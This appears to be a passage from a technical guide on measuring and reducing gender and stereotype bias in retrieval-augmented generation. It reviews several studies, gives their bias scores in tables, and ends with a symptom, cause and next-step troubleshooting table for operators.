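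Size is a poor basis for choosing a generator. Avula and colleagues conclude that larger models write fairer answers, although the 1B model was fairer than the 3B model when given eight passages. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 models on summaries of news from left, centre and right, and found that mid-sized models were usually fairer than the largest. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the largest Llama that Avula and colleagues tested has only 8 billion parameters, while Huang and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion.

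Part of the gap may come from chance rather than from the model favoring a group. Suppose a list has four passages about women and four about men, and the answer draws equally on two of the eight, picked at random. Both will be from the same group 43% of the time, so the average unfairness is 0.21, even though the list scores 0 and the model has no preference. Chance would have less effect on an answer that draws on more passages, which could explain why the gap narrowed with longer contexts. Squaring also hides which group gains, so an operator should also average the signed difference between the list's share and the answer's share.

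### Accuracy by the group a question concerns

Even if the answers name women and men equally often, they may be less accurate when the question is about a woman. Dehghan and McDonald tested this kind of inequality, though not for gender. They grouped Wikipedia articles by popularity, age of the topic, age of the article and first letter of the title, with four groups for each attribute. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote an article from its title or a title from its article, with ten retrieved examples or none. The researchers measured accuracy with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with the real text from 0 to 100.

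Retrieval raised the average score for both tasks, but the groups did not benefit equally. The table gives the gap between the best and worst group for Gemma on geography:

| Task and grouping | No documents | BM25 | Two other retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing articles, by popularity | 8.3 | 20.8 | 16.8 to 17.8 |
| Writing articles, by first letter | 4.0 | 11.0 | 8.9 to 12.4 |
| Writing titles, by popularity | 24.8 | 13.9 | 9.6 to 9.9 |
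| Writing titles, by first letter | 20.7 | 13.2 | 12.8 to 12.9 |

Retrieval widened the gaps in most of the study's settings. It at least doubled the popularity gap for articles but roughly halved it for titles. The alphabetical groups are a useful control because nobody expects a system to discriminate by a title's first letter. Their gaps of 9 to 13 points suggest that much of the measured inequality comes from small samples. There were only 144 geography questions, or about 36 per group.

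Equal gains and equal accuracy can also conflict. The most unequal gains in the study, with a range of 36.7 points, came from writing geography titles with BM25, grouped by popularity. Yet the accuracy gap there fell from 24.8 to 13.9 points. This is possible only if one group started at least 22.8 points behind another and finished at least 11.9 points ahead of it. An operator should therefore report each group's final accuracy as well as its gain.

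Dehghan and McDonald then compared each group's accuracy with three properties of its documents: exposure (how many reached the model), utility (how much each improved the answer on its own) and attribution (how many implied the answer). All three were usually related to accuracy in the same direction, but that direction varied. In military history, the popularity groups with more exposure, utility and attribution tended to gain more accuracy. For cities grouped by the age of the topic, groups with more of these properties tended to gain less. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that groups that started with low scores had more room to improve, even with few useful documents.

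These correlations are weak evidence about causes. Each is based on only four groups, so a perfect correlation in one direction or the other would appear by chance once in 12 tries, before averaging over retrievers. Exposure also counts a group's documents across all questions, including questions about other groups. The results therefore don't show that adding documents about rural counties would improve answers about those counties. For gender, a direct test would be to ask factual questions about individual women and men, such as what Hana Meisel founded, and compare accuracy before and after rebalancing.

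### Equal shares of stereotyped documents

A list made up entirely of sentences like "Girls are better at reading and boys are better at math" would score as balanced on every measure of group share, because each sentence is half about girls and half about boys. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example in which documents including that sentence changed a model's answer from "unknown" to "the girl", although the question didn't contain enough information to choose.

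The study built a collection of 64,142 sentences, divided into stereotypes and anti-stereotypes (such as "men don't know how to drive"). It gave 16 models ten retrieved sentences each with questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones, on questions where the right answer is "unknown":

| Gender questions | No documents | Stereotypes only | Both kinds | Anti-stereotypes only |
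|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (instruction-tuned), English | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini, English | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Average of five models, Chinese | 9.0 | 31.8 | 11.4 | −8.3 |
| Average of five models, Japanese | 1.5 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

In English, stereotyped documents raised the gender score of all 16 models, and anti-stereotyped ones lowered it for 13, even though the prompt told the models that the texts might contain stereotypes and that they should focus on the question. The effect mostly carried over to Chinese and Japanese, with exceptions such as age bias in Japanese, which fell from 24.6 to 23.8. The Chinese and Japanese collections were machine translations, and native speakers found that 16% of a sample of Japanese translations had lost gender pronouns.

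The share of stereotyped documents retrieved did not predict the bias score either. BM25 retrieved the smallest share (46%), but GPT-3.5's bias score was highest with it, at 17.4. Contriever retrieved the largest share (59%), and the score was 9.8.

A gender quota therefore does not measure how the selected biographies portray women. A system could meet a 40% target with texts that describe women agronomists mainly as wives and assistants, and FARO would give those texts the same group value as any other biography of a woman. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala had GPT-4o rate sentences from −3 (strongly anti-stereotyped) to +3 (strongly stereotyped). Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with those of three trained annotators on 60 cases, which is good enough to flag passages for a person to review but not to remove them automatically.

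### When screening the collection isn't enough

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that answers could become less fair even when the collection had been fully screened for biased documents. They tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on three tasks: predicting students' reading scores, answering BBQ questions and continuing dialogues. The collections ranged from 0% to 100% biased examples. Hu and colleagues describe the experiments in detail in a 2024 preprint.

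Making 20% of the examples biased was enough to produce biased answers. With no biased examples, all four models still predicted reading scores less fairly by gender than they did without documents. On BBQ, most kinds of bias got worse to some extent, and the GPT models consistently became more biased on age, gender and socioeconomic status. Hu and colleagues attribute this to confidence. After reading relevant documents, the models replied "I do not know" less often and guessed more, and some of the extra guesses followed stereotypes.

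The BBQ result may have another explanation. The screened documents came from questions with enough information to answer, each paired with its correct answer. In BBQ, that answer is always one of the people mentioned, so the model received no examples in which "unknown" was right. Adding such examples would test this explanation. The reading result is also ambiguous, because girls scored higher than boys in the 2009 tests used. Accurate records could therefore lead a model to predict more high scores for girls, which would fail any fairness test that requires equal rates.

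Screening only for gender can miss other documents that affect answers about gender. For GPT-4o, biased documents about disability or physical appearance made answers about gender identity less fair, even though every document about gender identity was fair. Different categories had this effect for GPT-4o mini, so the links between specific categories may be noise. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala found a similar effect. Their collection had no documents labelled as about nationality, so the nationality questions mostly retrieved stereotypes about race, and GPT-3.5's bias score on those questions rose from 17.8 to 24.1.

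In both studies, summarising the retrieved texts before the model read them helped somewhat. With stereotyped documents, a neutral summary cut the bias score from 14.5 to 6.4 for GPT-3.5 and from 24.0 to 18.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Training Qwen on examples of less biased replies lowered its score only to 21.7. But for the student's question, a summary could leave out one of the agronomists, so an operator who uses summaries should count the people in them.

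Refusals also need their own check, as the change in "I do not know" replies shows. Hu and colleagues counted refusals as unbiased, and the smaller Llama model refused about 10% of questions even without documents. A refusal is correct for a BBQ question that doesn't give enough information, but it is a failure when a student asks for notable agronomists. Evaluators should include both kinds of question in test sets and measure the refusal rate for each separately.

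### Does the lean come from retrieval or from the generator?

The Amazon regression suggests that answers inherit most of their unfairness from the list. The experiments with stereotyped collections also show that changing the documents changes the answers. But they reveal a second influence, which is clearest when two models receive the same mixtures of documents:

| Stereotyped share of the collection | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Difference |
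|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.0 | 4.6 | 19.4 |
| 75% | 20.7 | 2.6 | 18.1 |
| 50% | 15.4 | −3.1 | 18.5 |
| 25% | 11.5 | −5.3 | 16.8 |
| 0% | 10.2 | −8.4 | 18.6 |

Changing the documents from all stereotypes to none lowered the score by 13 to 14 points for both instruction-tuned models. The two models stayed 17 to 19 points apart at every mixture, so the choice of model affected the score more than the mixture did. Adding the same documents widened the gap between them, which was 12 points without any documents.

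Park and colleagues found evidence that the generator contributes to bias in a more ordinary system, where answers favoured men on some topics even though the women's articles reached the top five more often. Retrieval can also counteract a model's own bias. Parihar and Cheng gave Llama 3 8B text from Wikipedia or the web instead of collections of stereotypes. Its overall bias on three combined benchmarks fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia text and 2.31 with web text, but socioeconomic bias rose.

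When Parihar and Cheng told the model to reason step by step, retrieval raised bias instead of lowering it, from 2.77 without documents to 3.41 with Wikipedia text and 3.53 with web text. They write that the benefits of retrieval persist with reasoning, but they base this on weaker correlations between bias and the tone of the replies, not on the bias scores. The experiment used one run of an older model, so it doesn't settle what happens with current reasoning models. It does mean that the results of a check done without reasoning may not hold once reasoning is switched on.

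The claim that retrieval drives the lean is therefore partly right. Documents can change the lean a great deal, but a balanced list produces balanced answers only if the generator adds no lean of its own. An operator can measure the generator's part by keeping the documents fixed and changing one label. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues did this for authorship in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), adding only information about whether a human or an AI had written each document. According to Dehghan and McDonald, the models could become biased towards documents with a human author. An operator could test for gender bias in the same way by swapping the names in fictional biographies, as in the fuller golden-document test.

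### Newer models, longer answers and agents

No published study seems to have tracked a group's share from the retrieved list to the answer in a model released in 2026. The newest generator Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala used is o4-mini, from 2025. The longest input in the Amazon study was about 33,000 characters, which is short for current models. It is unknown whether the gap keeps narrowing with hundreds of documents.

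Counting names isn't enough to check balance in longer answers, because an answer can name two women and two men but give each man three sentences and each woman a clause. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) traces each fact in an answer to a left-, centre- or right-leaning source. It argues that a model has to choose a few of the many facts retrieved, and that this choice can amplify one side even if every fact is correct. The same method would work for facts about women and men.

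In the news summaries studied by Huang and colleagues, the models gave centrist views too little space and partisan views too much. The order of the articles had no significant effect on fairness. Prompting for fairness helped some models but not others, and no method tested reliably preserved the original articles' tone towards the people in them. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, distinguish the fairness of a single summary from fairness across many, so a test of long answers should report both.

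Demographic rebalancing seems to be untested in agents that search repeatedly. *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes that four well-known benchmarks of agents' abilities don't vary anyone's demographic group. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, warns that bias in early steps may shape later ones, but doesn't measure this itself.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. They gave two models 200 medical questions and let each search a fixed pool of studies four times. Each study had a score from −1 to +1 for which side of the question it supported. When supporting studies came first instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies the models read changed by 0.24. An operator could use the same design for gender by running a model twice on the same pool, with women's biographies first in one run and men's first in the other,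 and comparing which ones it opens. Xiao and colleagues also replaced the model's choice of documents with a random one, and its decision to stop with a fixed number of searches. These changes show whether a lean toward one side comes from what the model opens or from when it stops.

An agent also writes its own queries, and small changes in wording can matter. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added irrelevant demographic details to texts and asked three small models to judge their sentiment using retrieved comments. The details changed up to a third of the results, most often when they concerned race. Repeating a question with and without such a detail is an easy way to test any system, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

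### From symptom to next step

An operator should run the checks in the order of the pipeline, because an imbalance in the list makes every later result harder to interpret. The operator should also repeat them for each topic, because a single average can hide differences between topics. In Dehghan and McDonald's study, the widest popularity gap for writing articles with retrieval was 20.8 points in geography but 7.9 in military history.

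| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The list misses its target | Too few candidates from one group, or wrong labels | Enlarge the pool, run a second search for that group, and check a sample of labels by hand |
| The list is balanced, but the answers make little use of women's biographies | The added texts are weak, off-topic or in positions the model neglects | Read the unused texts, then test the same texts in another order |
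| The answers use women's biographies but name mostly men | The model adds names from memory or takes only background facts from the women's texts | Compare with answers written without documents, and tell the model to name only people in the documents |
| The lean remains when each candidate has one golden document | The generator has its own lean, or the order of the options matters | Swap the options first, then try another generator or correct its output probabilities |
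| Shares are equal, but answers describe women in stereotyped roles | The documents contain stereotypes | Rate and replace the worst passages, or summarise them and check that every person remains |
| The lean shrinks while refusals rise | Refusals count as zero | Recalculate the lean among answered questions |
| The model guesses more often when nobody could know the answer | The documents make it more confident | Add examples in which "unknown" is the right answer |
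| Accuracy falls for questions about one group | Rebalancing has removed useful documents | Compare each group's accuracy before and after, and set a minimum relevance score |
| The average is near zero, but topics lean in opposite directions | The leans cancel out | Collect more questions per topic, then correct each topic separately |
| An agent's answers lean although every result list is balanced | It opens more documents about one group or stops early | Log what it opens, reverse the order and fix the number of searches |
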